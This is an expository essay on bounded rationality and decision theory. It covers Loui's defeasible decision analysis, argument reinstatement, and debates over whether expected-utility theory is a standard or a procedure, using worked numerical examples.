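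An economist might call the third firm the true optimiser because its procedure has the highest profit after all costs, and as an outside description this is correct. But the firm can't choose the procedure on the grounds that it is optimal without first working out that it is, and then it would earn less than 97, so optimising is a reason for choosing a procedure only when finding the optimum is cheap enough.

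Lipman, who came across Mongin and Walliser's work after completing his own, says that their approach and conclusions differ from his. The two sets of conclusions need not contradict each other, because a modeller may be able to describe all of an agent's options, including every way of thinking about them, even if the agent would waste resources by trying to find the best one.

But an agent who may stop without finding an optimum needs some way to tell a good stopping place from a bad one. If the firm's usual output in the example earned 70 instead of 97, a firm that asks whether to optimise would find that it should, and would end up with 100 − 5 − 1 = 94, while a firm that never asks would stay at 70. Before doing any analysis, a firm doesn't know whether its habit is worth 97 or 70, so it has to decide whether to investigate based on reasons it already has, such as a fall in sales or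 a rival that is doing better.

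## Treating each analysis as an argument that can be overturned

A fall in sales gives a firm a reason to investigate its habits, but if the firm then learns that a strike closed half its shops, the reason loses its force. Such a reason is *defeasible*, meaning that it supports a conclusion until further information overturns it. In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui proposed treating a whole decision analysis the same way. (He presented the paper in 1989, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and the date of 2013 belongs to a later online posting.)

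A decision analyst usually draws a decision tree, a diagram of the available acts and what may follow each one. Loui treats each tree as an argument for an act. If two arguments conflict and one uses all the information in the other and more, it defeats the other. An agent may act on an argument that nothing has defeated, even if a longer analysis would have changed her mind.

### Three rules

T(P, s) means that the agent can show that property P holds in state s, contr(P) is the amount P contributes to utility, and u(s) is the utility of s. P can be one property or several together. Each of Loui's three rules supplies a defeasible reason.

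1. *Adding.* The contribution of two properties together is the sum of their separate contributions: contr(P & Q) = contr(P) + contr(Q).
2. *Valuing a state by its known properties.* T(P, s) is a reason to conclude that u(s) = contr(P).
3. *Looking ahead.* If s may lead to states s₁, …, sₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, that is a reason to conclude that u(s) = Σ pᵢ × u(sᵢ).

The agent, like Pollock's, stores a separate number for a combination only where adding the numbers for its parts would give the wrong total. In Loui's example, smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, but together they contribute −60 rather than −70. The entry for the combination is more specific than the rule for adding, so it defeats the sum.

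The rules can support different acts at different stages of one analysis. Suppose a smoker thinks that giving up would be unpleasant, with a contribution of −25. She puts her chance of cancer at 0.2 if she keeps smoking and 0.04 if she gives up. (These three figures are invented.)

| What she takes into account | Keep smoking | Give up | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoking, or the unpleasantness of giving up | −20 | −25 | keep smoking |
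| the same, and the chance of cancer | −28 | −27 | give up |

The top row uses only the rule for valuing a state by its known properties. In the bottom row, she looks ahead, so smoking scores 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28. If she had forgotten the exception and used −70, it would have scored −30. The argument for giving up defeats the argument for smoking because it uses everything in that argument and adds the risk of cancer.

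Sometimes each of two arguments includes something the other leaves out. Suppose the smoker has also done an analysis that ignores cancer but includes the weight she would gain if she gave up, which lowers the utility of giving up by 0.5. That analysis gives −20 for smoking and −25.5 for giving up, so it favours smoking. The analysis that includes cancer but leaves out weight favours giving up. Neither defeats the other, but she can resolve the conflict by combining them, which gives −28 for smoking and −27.5 for giving up.

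This seems far from Savage's view, on which −20 was never the utility of smoking. But Loui holds in a companion paper, *Two Heuristic Functions for Decision* (1989), that one can keep the axioms that lead to numerical utilities. The defeasibility then comes from the difficulty of knowing exactly what one is valuing. On this reading, the smoker's tastes stay the same between the rows of the table, but she learns that what she had valued as smoking was really smoking with a one in five chance of cancer.

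### An argument that restores another

New information can also reinstate an act the agent had rejected. Loui gives an example that uses letters for three acts and four properties. The acts could be visiting a Thai restaurant, a pub or a French restaurant.

| Argument | What it uses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| for the Thai restaurant | good food there (3), the pub is close by (1) | go to the Thai restaurant |
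| against the Thai restaurant | good food there (3), excellent food at the French restaurant (5) | don't go to the Thai restaurant |
| about the French restaurant | excellent food there and a long wait, taken together (2) | the French restaurant is worth 2 |

Loui uses P for good Thai food, Q for the nearby pub, R for excellent French food and S for the long wait. The published paper assigns the 5 to Q, which must be a misprint for R, because Q already has a contribution of 1 and Loui later says that the third act is worth 5 in the argument against the first.

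The information about the long wait defeats the claim that the French restaurant is worth 5, and the argument against the Thai restaurant depended on that claim. The argument for the Thai restaurant therefore stands again, without any new support. Logicians call this *reinstatement*. Loui sees no need for an argument to answer every possible objection in advance when the agent can answer each one as it comes up.

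Pollock, who also worked on defeasible reasoning, had published a procedure for finding out which arguments stand. Prakken and Horty describe it in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. The first round accepts every argument that doesn't defeat itself. Each later round accepts an argument only if no argument accepted in the previous round defeats it. An argument stands if it is accepted in every round from some point onwards. In this procedure, two conflicting arguments of equal strength defeat each other, as the arguments for and against the Thai restaurant do here.

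| Round | For the Thai restaurant | Against the Thai restaurant | About the French restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | accept | accept |
| 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| 2 | accept | reject | accept |
| 3 | accept | reject | accept |

Nothing changes after the second round, so the argument for the Thai restaurant stands. If nobody had mentioned the wait, the arguments for and against would both have been accepted in even rounds and rejected in odd ones forever, so neither would stand. To get an answer, the diner would have to compare all three restaurants at once, at 3, 1 and 5, and would choose the French one.

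Reinstatement can also mislead her. Suppose the wait lowered the French restaurant's value only to 4. The value of 5 would still be wrong, so the argument that relied on it would still be defeated, which would reinstate the argument for the Thai restaurant. But the French restaurant would still be better, by 4 to 3. She would have to notice this and construct a new argument before time ran out.

The logician John Horty objected to a different kind of reinstatement. Suppose that Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in one department have at least half a million. If the fact about the department defeats the fact about new employees and so restores the fact about employees in general, it follows that new employees in that department are millionaires, which is far too strong. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the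 Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, agrees that the conclusion is wrong but attributes it to how the facts are written down, and proposes adding that being new makes somebody an exception to the generalisation about employees, however much money the department's staff have.

Horty's objection applies to what Prakken calls *direct* reinstatement, where all three arguments conflict in their final conclusions. In the restaurant example, the information about the wait attacks only an intermediate step, the value of the French restaurant. The reinstatement is therefore *indirect*, and the objection does not apply.

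A direct case could still arise under Loui's rules. Suppose a concert is worth 10 for the music, −5 when the crowd is also considered, and 3 when a private box is added as well. The 10 doesn't return, because the analysis with the box includes the music and defeats the 10 as well as the −5. But if the analysis with the box had concluded only that the concert was worth at least 1, it wouldn't contradict the 10, and the 10 could come back. Bodanza and Alessio (2017) found in *Rethinking specificity in defeasible reasoning and its effect in argument reinstatement* that restoring less specific arguments can produce fallacious justifications, and that this problem affects a working system called DeLP.

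### Acting when time runs out

Loui's agent looks for arguments until her time runs out and then acts on whichever argument stands. In the companion paper, Loui describes this as an *anytime algorithm*, a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced for a procedure that has an answer ready whenever somebody interrupts it and can improve the answer if it keeps running.

This avoids the regress of deciding how to decide, because the agent starts with whatever argument she has, without first reasoning about whether or how to start. An argument about how much to think affects her choice only if she happens to construct one.

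Loui allows such arguments. In one of his examples, an agent values acting now at 15 and expanding her analysis at 10, a figure based partly on a 0.3 chance of finding a better act. This gives her a reason to act now, but a friend who knows of several better acts could overturn it. Loui points out that once the agent has an argument for acting now, she still has to decide whether to spend time looking for an argument against it. This difficulty is Hamlet's problem again, and Loui mostly avoids it by assuming that time runs out.

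The assumption fits a traveller at a car-rental desk better than it fits Aethelred, who had years to think about retirement. He had no deadline, so he could have acted on his first argument or waited for his thirtieth, and the three rules give no reason to prefer either.

Time may also run out when two arguments conflict and neither prevails. Loui mentions Jon Doyle's suggestion that being unable to choose between two acts is itself a reason to do one of them. Loui would also allow other non-numerical reasons, such as that an act meets the agent's aspirations, or that one of two nearly equal acts is robust. In another of his examples, the agent follows an argument based on short-term considerations over a conflicting one based on long-term considerations. Loui acknowledges that he has no rules for producing such reasons or for weighing them against expected utilities.

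In Loui's imagined telephone call to Howard Raiffa, one possible answer was to start with whatever comes to mind and refine the model later. Loui describes his whole project as an attempt to find the logic of decision analysis for someone who gives that answer.

### Objections and replies

An agent who keeps changing her valuations may be vulnerable to a *utility pump*, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her where she started, only poorer. For example, the diner holds a reservation at the Thai restaurant, worth 3 to her, and would pay almost 2 to exchange it for one at the French restaurant, which she values at 5. After she hears about the wait, she would pay almost 1 to change back. If she makes both trades, she has her original reservation again and has lost almost 3.

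Loui replies to betting arguments that somebody who has committed herself to one act won't go on to take the other. This doesn't help her if she can exchange reservations freely. But the dealer can't repeat the trades, because she now knows about the wait. To take more money from her, he would have to keep finding considerations she had missed.

Thomason objected that the rule for adding contributions assumes they are independent. Contributions often interact, as smoking and cancer do, and they may also overlap. Someone who counts −10 for getting wet and −15 for getting soaked gets −25 for one walk in the rain. But the rule is only a default, so once she notices the error, she can correct it with one entry for the combination. Loui adds, fairly, that his proposal as a whole doesn't depend on this rule. Any concise way of getting a utility from a description would do, and he expects the best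 one to vary between people and applications. He had already tried another, based on a suggestion from Lenhart Schubert.

Others thought the proposal was only the kind of search that chess programs already do. Such a program gives rough scores to the positions at the ends of its lines of play and improves its choice by searching deeper. Loui also compares the analysis of personal decisions to this, with averages over chance events in place of the opponent's best replies, but he sees two differences. His agent can improve a valuation by considering more properties of the same state, without looking further ahead. More importantly, the agent's arguments can defeat and restore one another, and he thinks game-tree search has nothing that corresponds to this.

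His example only partly supports this claim. A program that kept a current score for each restaurant would start with 3 for the Thai restaurant and 1 for the pub, add the French restaurant at 5, and then lower that score to 2 because of the wait. It would switch from Thai to French and back without any theory of reinstatement. If the wait had lowered the French score only to 4, the program would correctly have stayed with the French restaurant. When every consideration becomes a number, keeping the latest scores gives the same result more simply. Arguments have a clearer advantage when a consideration attacks a piece of reasoning without supplying a new score.

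The computer scientist Judea Pearl had a practical worry that Loui was replacing heuristic search, which people knew how to do efficiently, with a kind of reasoning that nobody yet knew how to do efficiently. Loui called this a valid concern. If each new argument only extends the previous argument's tree and defeats that argument, ordinary search methods are enough. For anything richer, the agent needs a general system for defeasible reasoning until somebody finds patterns that allow faster methods. Loui was optimistic about controlling such reasoning under limited resources.

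He had some grounds for optimism. *A Mathematical Treatment of Defeasible Reasoning and its Implementation* (Simari and Loui, 1989) describes the system underneath his proposal. The system borrows the computer scientist David Poole's idea that more specific information takes precedence, and Pollock's account of which arguments stand. Simari and Loui prove that the search for justified conclusions eventually ends, but it could still take too long, and to write a program they had to restrict the language to simple rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

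### When more information makes an argument worse

Loui leaves open a more serious objection, which is that an argument with more information need not be better if the added information is one-sided. Suppose a purchase has ten properties that each add 1 to its value and ten that each subtract 1, so it is worth 0. The buyer could instead have something worth 2. She has thought of one good property and one bad one, so she values the purchase at 0 and correctly turns it down. A salesman then truthfully points out five more good properties. Her new argument includes everything in the old one and so defeats it. She now values the purchase at 5, buys it, and is worse off by 2.

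The extra properties would probably have helped if she had come across them in random order. Suppose each property is equally likely to add or subtract 1, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the error in a total based on two of the twenty properties is √18, or about 4.2. It falls to √13, or about 3.6, with seven properties and to 0 with all twenty. So the rule that more information wins is reasonable when an agent's chance of thinking of a consideration doesn't depend on which side it favours. This condition fails when a salesman chooses which properties to mention, or when the buyer already wants the car.

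Kyburg, in *Normative and Descriptive Ideals*, makes a related complaint about beliefs. The principle that more specific information takes precedence works well when one class lies inside another. Most birds fly but penguins don't, so anyone who knows that Tweety is a penguin should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. If the principle means only that people should use all their evidence, it is indisputable but gives no concrete guidance. Kyburg finds it unclear how to apply any reading between these two. The buyer's case is harder still, because a total based on seven properties, six of them good, isn't a better guide to the purchase than a total based on two.

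A coherent Bayesian who knew that the salesman mentioned only good properties would have expected him to have several ready, so hearing them would hardly have raised her estimate. But to reason this way, she needs probabilities for properties that nobody has mentioned, and Loui's valuations by partial lists were meant to spare her that work.

The logic of argument offers a remedy that takes less computation. Pollock distinguished a *rebutting* defeater, which supports the opposite conclusion, from an *undercutting* one, which attacks the step from a reason to its conclusion. In an example Prakken and Horty report, an object that looks red is probably red, but learning that a red light is shining on it removes this reason without suggesting that the object is any other colour. "The list came from a salesman" works similarly. It undercuts the step from his list to the value of 5 without giving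 the buyer a reason to think the purchase bad, so her earlier argument stands again. A new score can't do this. The remedy still depends on her noticing where the list came from, which is harder when the enthusiasm is her own.

Loui (1992), in *Process and Policy*, moved towards another remedy by putting debate at the centre of reasoning. He argues that formal rules of disputation suit an agent who has limited resources and must search for one thing at a time. If such rules gave the cases for and against the purchase equal turns, the buyer would count five good properties and five bad ones and get the right total of 0. But equal turns can also mislead her. If the purchase had fifteen good properties and five bad ones, it would be worth 10, yet she would still value it at 0 if the debate stopped after five from each side.

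### What became of the proposal

In 1989 Loui described his work as incomplete. He had a Prolog program for the underlying logic and expected no major obstacle to adding his three rules. He hadn't yet combined them with planning methods or worked out how to control the search for arguments, and he had little experience of using particular rules for utility. By 1992 his work had widened to defeasible reasoning in general. He wanted to correct the view that a rational person's beliefs are constrained, not constructed, and he blamed that view on the success of mathematical logic. Shafer had made much the same complaint about Savage's view of preferences.

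Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, set out a logic that derives an agent's goals from statements about what she prefers and what is normally the case. Somebody who prefers to walk to work in normal weather can adopt that as a goal without assigning a number to every kind of weather.

The logic of argument developed further than the theory of choice Loui had wanted to build on it. Prakken and Horty place Loui among several researchers in artificial intelligence who, by the late 1980s, had independently begun to treat defeasible reasoning as a contest between arguments. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung showed that one can study which arguments stand by looking only at which defeat which, regardless of their content, and a large literature followed. Pollock helped found this field and spent his later years on rational choice, but he didn't combine the two as Loui had proposed.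 Prakken and Horty note that his theory of decisions isn't based on arguments. His agent revises its master plan by comparing expected values.

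## Whether a standard of choice needs to model computation

Loui and Pollock both wanted a theory that an agent could follow while deciding what to do. A defender of expected-utility theory can reply that this confuses a *standard*, which settles which act is best given the agent's beliefs and desires, with a *procedure*, which is a way of arriving at an act. An answer key is a standard in this sense, since it gives the right answer to each sum without showing how to work it out. On this view, expected-utility theory is like an answer key, so the difficulty of working out the best act is no objection to it.

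In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the theory by arguing that it requires only that you perform the best act. Some writers think it also requires you to list all the acts open to you and calculate what each is worth. Suppose you are walking back to a shop to buy soap. At every step you could turn round, start running, check your shoelaces or hum the national anthem. On Schwarz's view, if the best act is to keep walking, and you do so without thinking about it, you have fully complied with the theory.

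Calculating can even be the wrong thing to do. A musician who tried to work out the expected utility of every note she could play next would probably ruin her performance. Even if she kept playing, she would probably enjoy it less.

It would still be strange if people maximised expected utility by luck. Schwarz points out that one act is often plainly better than the rest, and that plans and habits can make the best act easy to find. For example, someone who has decided to go to the shop is usually reluctant to abandon the plan. Once she counts that reluctance among her values, carrying on is reliably the best act unless she learns something surprising. Schwarz concludes that habits, instincts and rules of thumb, which people often present as alternatives to maximising expected utility, may be efficient ways of doing it.

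This argument works partly by changing what counts as best. Suppose carrying on is worth 10, turning back is worth 11, and the person adds 3 for keeping to her plan. Carrying on is then the better choice, at 13 to 11, even if she made the plan by mistake. Similarly, a soldier who cares enough about obeying orders will maximise his expected utility by obeying almost any order.

### Left, right or calculate

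In a 2017 blog post, *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz gives an argument that it almost never is. An agent at a fork in the road can go left, go right, or stop to calculate the expected utility of each road and then take the better one. The value of each road depends on whether the world is bright or dark.

| Act | Bright (0.6) | Dark (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
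| Left | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |

Suppose calculating costs 0.3, whichever road she then takes. Let q be the probability that the calculation sends her left. Schwarz assumes that its result is independent of whether the world is bright or dark, because it depends only on her own probabilities and utilities. Then

EU(Calculate) = q × 6 + (1 − q) × 4.4 − 0.3,

which is never more than 5.7. Going left at once is worth 6. Other figures lead to the same conclusion, since an average can't be higher than its highest term, and the calculation also has a cost. In the formula for the value of a computation, no result would change the expected utility of either road, so the calculation is worth nothing before costs.

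A bet on a digit of π differs from the choice at the fork, because the result of computing the digit is closely connected with whether the bet wins. The agent at the fork learns nothing about the world ahead of her by multiplying 0.6 by 10.

If she is coherent and knows her probabilities and utilities, she would learn nothing by calculating. It follows from what she knows that going left scores 6, and a coherent agent is certain of everything that follows from what she knows. If she doesn't know her probabilities and utilities, it is unclear what she would put into the calculation. Schwarz thinks the person we usually have in mind knows the numbers but hasn't put them together. That makes her incoherent, so it is no longer clear that maximising expected utility is the right standard for her.

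Suppose she knows every figure in the table except those in the last column, and thinks each road equally likely to be the one that scores 6. Guessing is then worth 5.2 to her and calculating is worth 6 − 0.3 = 5.7, so she should calculate. But according to the table, she should go left immediately and save the 0.3. Both recommendations maximise expected utility, but the first takes account of her uncertainty about the sum as well as her probabilities for bright and dark, while the second uses only those probabilities.

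Schwarz considers another solution, comparing calculation only with other ways of reaching a decision, such as trusting one's instincts. Halpern and Pass do something similar by having the agent choose a machine, and calculating is then sometimes the better choice. But Schwarz doubts that the agent has to choose a way of deciding before she can go left, since that would start the regress of deciding how to decide. If the regress can stop at some level, he asks, why can't it stop one level earlier, with her going left? He isn't convinced by this solution, but he doesn't rule it out.

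### Testing the defence

The distinction between standard and procedure deals well with the effort of searching for acts. Schwarz mentions people who go to a shop and forget the soap, or walk along a highway because a nicer route through the park doesn't occur to them. The better act was available, and they would have preferred it, so they made a mistake. A standard that excused them because they hadn't thought of the act would be worse. The same applies to the cook who never thinks of floating the egg.

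A critic may ask which acts count as available. In an example from Icard, a person entering an unfamiliar maze can physically walk straight to the goal, but telling her to do so would be useless. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that she doesn't know the layout, so each route has only a small probability of being the right one, and the theory ranks routes by those probabilities.

This answer fails when her ignorance is logical. Schwarz imagines offering you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You could win by saying "181 and 457", which follows from simpler facts that you are nearly certain of. If a conclusion follows from two premises that each have a probability above 0.99, the chance that either is false is below 0.02, so the conclusion's probability is above 0.98. By the rules of probability, you should therefore be confident of the factors and name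 them. Few people could do so in ten seconds, and it seems harsh to call the rest irrational.

Someone who defends expected utility as a standard of choice can't reply that finding the act is a matter for procedure, because the standard itself contains probabilities. It doesn't determine which act is best until we know which probabilities to use.

We might judge choices by the probabilities you would have if you had drawn every conclusion from what you know. By that standard, failing to say "181 and 457" is irrational, and so is playing chess the way people ordinarily do. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Schwarz notes that two ideal players who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move.

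If we use the agent's actual probabilities instead, they may conflict. The person in the earlier example gave a probability of 0.5 to the bank being open but only 0.2 to a statement equivalent to "the bank or the post office is open". Suppose an errand is worth 10 if at least one of them is open and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 2 if she uses her probability for that statement, but at least 5 if she uses her probability for the bank alone. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether she should prefer the errand to a guaranteed 4.

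Hacking's repair, which requires an agent to respect only the logical connections she has found, gives more sensible results. But which act is best then depends on which inferences she has made, so the standard has to include some description of her reasoning, which the defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

There is also a question about which utilities count. Loui's values favoured the Alfa until he thought of the chairman, and then they favoured the economy car. He should rent the Alfa if the earlier values count, but if the later ones do, someone has to specify how much analysis they must reflect, since he might go on to think of something else. Schwarz observes that an ideal agent weighs every attribute of every outcome, while real people attend to the attributes that a description brings to mind. In experiments, people look more favourably on an act that would save exactly 600 of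 1,000 people when they read about 600 survivors than about 400 deaths.

### Three uses of a theory

The driver in Icard's example, who is speeding towards a fork and should pick a road without deliberating, illustrates a conflict between three claims:

1. In any choice, a person can consult the theory to decide what to do.
2. Consulting the theory is a form of deliberation.
3. In some choices, the theory implies that she shouldn't deliberate.

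Icard gives up the claim that an agent can always consult the theory. The claims conflict only if she must be able to consult the theory without violating it, since a driver could consult it and crash. Someone who regards the theory purely as a standard can give up the same claim without losing anything.

Icard distinguishes between using the theory to design an agent, to assess one and to deliberate about what to do. The case of the governor who paid for dead cobras illustrates the difference. An official who trains governors can use her own estimates of the problems they will face, and teach them to ask how people might profit from a rule. When she says that a governor "could" ask this question, she means only that she could train him to ask it.

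A critic can say afterwards that the governor ought to have asked, even if the question could not have occurred to him at the time. Icard justifies such criticism on the grounds that it can improve people's reasoning on later occasions. This justification works for someone who will govern again, but less well for Aethelred, who would retire only once.

When the governor deliberates, he can consider only lines of thought he knows how to carry out. "Find the flaw in the plan" isn't one of them unless he has some idea of how to look for it.

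In a 2009 book, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez drew a related distinction between using decision theory to guide action, to assess it, and to explain or predict it. He argued that no version of the theory can serve all three purposes. In one of his examples, a surgeon values "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" differently, although the patient is the murderer. We need to treat these as two outcomes to predict what the surgeon will do, but we may need to treat them as one to judge whether his preferences are consistent.

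Bermúdez also argued in *Decision Theory and Rationality* that a theory has authority to assess people only because it can guide them. Buchak (2009), in her review, finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. People assess how an agent has set up her decision problem, including whether she has identified all the available acts, and on Bermúdez's own account she can't use the theory to deliberate about that. Buchak therefore finds it more plausible that a theory can be normative without guiding action. She also suggests that missing an available act may be a different kind of fault from the irrationality that decision theory studies. This would protect the theory from its critics' charge, but it would also concede their point that a person can satisfy the theory and still choose badly because she overlooked an act.

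### Good methods and bad choices

Separating the standard of choice from the procedure for choosing also lets us call a procedure reasonable when it leads to a worse choice. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of a woman booking a hotel room for a conference. She decides to take the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and ends up with a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Her method was reasonable, but she would probably change her mind if somebody showed her the two rooms together.

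Herbert Simon judged behaviour by the deliberation that led to it, and on that view she was rational to book the worse room. Thorstad objects that this forces us to give acts and methods the same verdict. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Letting such quick answers stand may be a sensible policy, because checking them all would take too much effort, even though some of them, like this one, will be wrong.

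In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) argues instead that a choice itself can be rational without maximising expected utility. His example is a shopper who takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is leaking or badly dented. The shopper also opens a carton of eggs to look for cracks, but doesn't turn it over, because he dropped the eggs the one time he tried. Weatherson thinks people should often ignore small risks, since it is worth giving up some expected utility to use an easier way of choosing.

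Suppose the shopper takes the nearest can, which is slightly more likely to be bad than the one beside it. Weatherson could call his choice rational. A defender of the standard would say that the shopper chose the second-best can by a good method. Both would give him the same advice about how to shop, so at least part of their disagreement is about whether "rational" applies to his choice of can or to his method.

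### Keeping the rule and dropping an idealisation

Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, tries to account for the cost of deliberation while keeping the rule that a rational agent maximises utility. He compares this with progress in physics. Boyle's law, P₁V₁ = P₂V₂, relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature. Physicists can drop the restriction on temperature by using P₁V₁/T₁ = P₂V₂/T₂, and greater volume still tends to lower the pressure. Similarly, a theory of choice can begin with an agent who knows everything and maximises utility. If the theory then allows her to be uncertain, she still maximises, but she maximises expected utility.

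Weirich then limits how many considerations she can weigh effortlessly when valuing an option. To stay below the limit, she evaluates only an option's *consequences*, meaning the events that would occur if she took it and that she could prevent by taking another option.

In his example, John is deciding whether to exercise, and cares only about being healthy and being wise. He will be wise whatever he does, but healthy only if he exercises. Suppose health is worth 10 to him and wisdom 50. If John counts everything he cares about, exercising scores 60 and not exercising scores 50. If he counts only the consequences of his choice, they score 10 and 0. The ranking is the same because leaving out wisdom subtracts 50 from both scores.

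The subtraction works only if values add. Weirich argues that they do for things a person wants for their own sake, when she values each one only for what it logically implies. The flat-hunter's parking space was worth less near her work, but this needn't be a counterexample, because she presumably wanted the space to make her journeys easier. She then has to work out how each flat would affect her journeys before she can add any values, though.

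Weirich judges decisions, not the procedures behind them, but he takes the agent's abilities into account. An agent has a good excuse for not maximising if she can't identify the best act, or if the decision isn't important enough to justify the effort. A method that makes the best act easier to identify removes the excuse, so more people are required to maximise.

Weirich's model still assumes that the agent can identify the relevant considerations at no cost, so it leaves Loui's problem of turning stones unsolved. It also saves little effort when the options differ in many ways. A year at sea would change nearly everything the sailor cares about. If the two years differ in thirty respects and she can evaluate only ten, considering only the consequences still leaves her with too many to evaluate. The model avoids some deliberation but doesn't weigh the cost of the remaining deliberation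 against its benefit.

### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Weirich excuses people who can't meet the standard. Some critics go further and hold that a standard people can't meet doesn't apply to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates the principle that "ought" implies "can" with a ten-ton truck that has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth can't lift the truck, so it seems she has no duty to, though she may have a duty to phone for help.

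The philosopher Christopher Cherniak raised the same issue about consistency in 1986. Testing 140 independent beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false would mean checking 2¹⁴⁰ of them, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², which would take a very fast computer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes this as the number of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs have only 9,730 pairs.) If people can be required to do only what they are able to do, complete consistency can't be required of them.

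In 1985, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defended the view that a person's evidence determines which beliefs are justified. They argued that people can meet some standards only by going beyond normal human limits. If a mother can't bring herself to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime, for example, that evidence may still justify believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee also mention teachers whose standard for an A is out of reach for most students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard no student could ever reach would be unreasonable, and adds that an argument about belief may not carry over to action.

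Expected-utility theory already includes a version of the principle for acts, since it ranks only the acts open to the agent, and lifting the truck isn't one of them. The dispute is about reasoning. You are able to say "181 and 457", so in one sense you can win the £100, but you can't find out in ten seconds that this is the right answer. Whether the principle counts against the theory therefore depends on whether "can" includes acts that a person could find only by luck.

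### Getting closer to the ideal

A defender can also say that an unreachable ideal is useful because people can approximate it. A reflective adult checks more of her beliefs for consistency than a small child does, and seems more rational for it, although neither could check them all. This argument works as long as each step towards the ideal is an improvement.

Correcting an error doesn't always improve a choice. Suppose a trip is worth 5 and staying at home is worth 4. A woman overestimates both the pleasure of the trip and its inconvenience by 3, so she correctly values it at 5 and goes. If she corrected only her estimate of the pleasure, she would value the trip at 2 and stay at home, which is the worse choice. The theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, is a general result of this kind in economics. When one condition for an optimum can't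 be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

Using more evidence can also do harm. Thorstad cites research on "less-is-more" effects, in which simple decision rules reliably do better than complex ones in some settings. For example, suppose new restaurants in a town are worth 5 to a diner on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and eating at home is worth 4. She is deciding whether to go back to one she has visited once, and her impression from that single visit has a random error with a standard deviation of 3.

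| How she treats her one visit | Average value of her choice |
|---|---|
| ignores it and goes back | 5.00 |
| takes it at face value | 4.74 |
| gives it the correct weight, one-tenth | 5.00 |

An ideal agent would use the evidence from the visit. A diner who uses it without knowing how much weight it deserves is more like the ideal agent than a diner who ignores it, but does worse. Giving the visit its correct weight improves on ignoring it by less than 0.001, so working out that weight isn't worth even a small effort.

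The psychologists Gigerenzer and Hertwig, writing with Hal Arkes, similarly argue that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, and that rules well adapted to a person's surroundings can lead to it. Icard likewise thinks that a limited agent may do better with a simple, incoherent model of its own thinking than with a complex and accurate one. Becoming coherent can also hurt, as in the case of the sailor whose rough and detailed values disagreed. If the detailed values were right, she should stay at home, but she will go to sea if she restores coherence by raising one of them to match the rough value.

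The defender can avoid these examples by saying that closeness to the ideal depends on how good a person's choices are, not on how much her reasoning resembles an ideal agent's. Getting closer is then an improvement by definition. But the sailor has to decide which of her numbers to change, and she can't tell from the standard which change would bring her closer.
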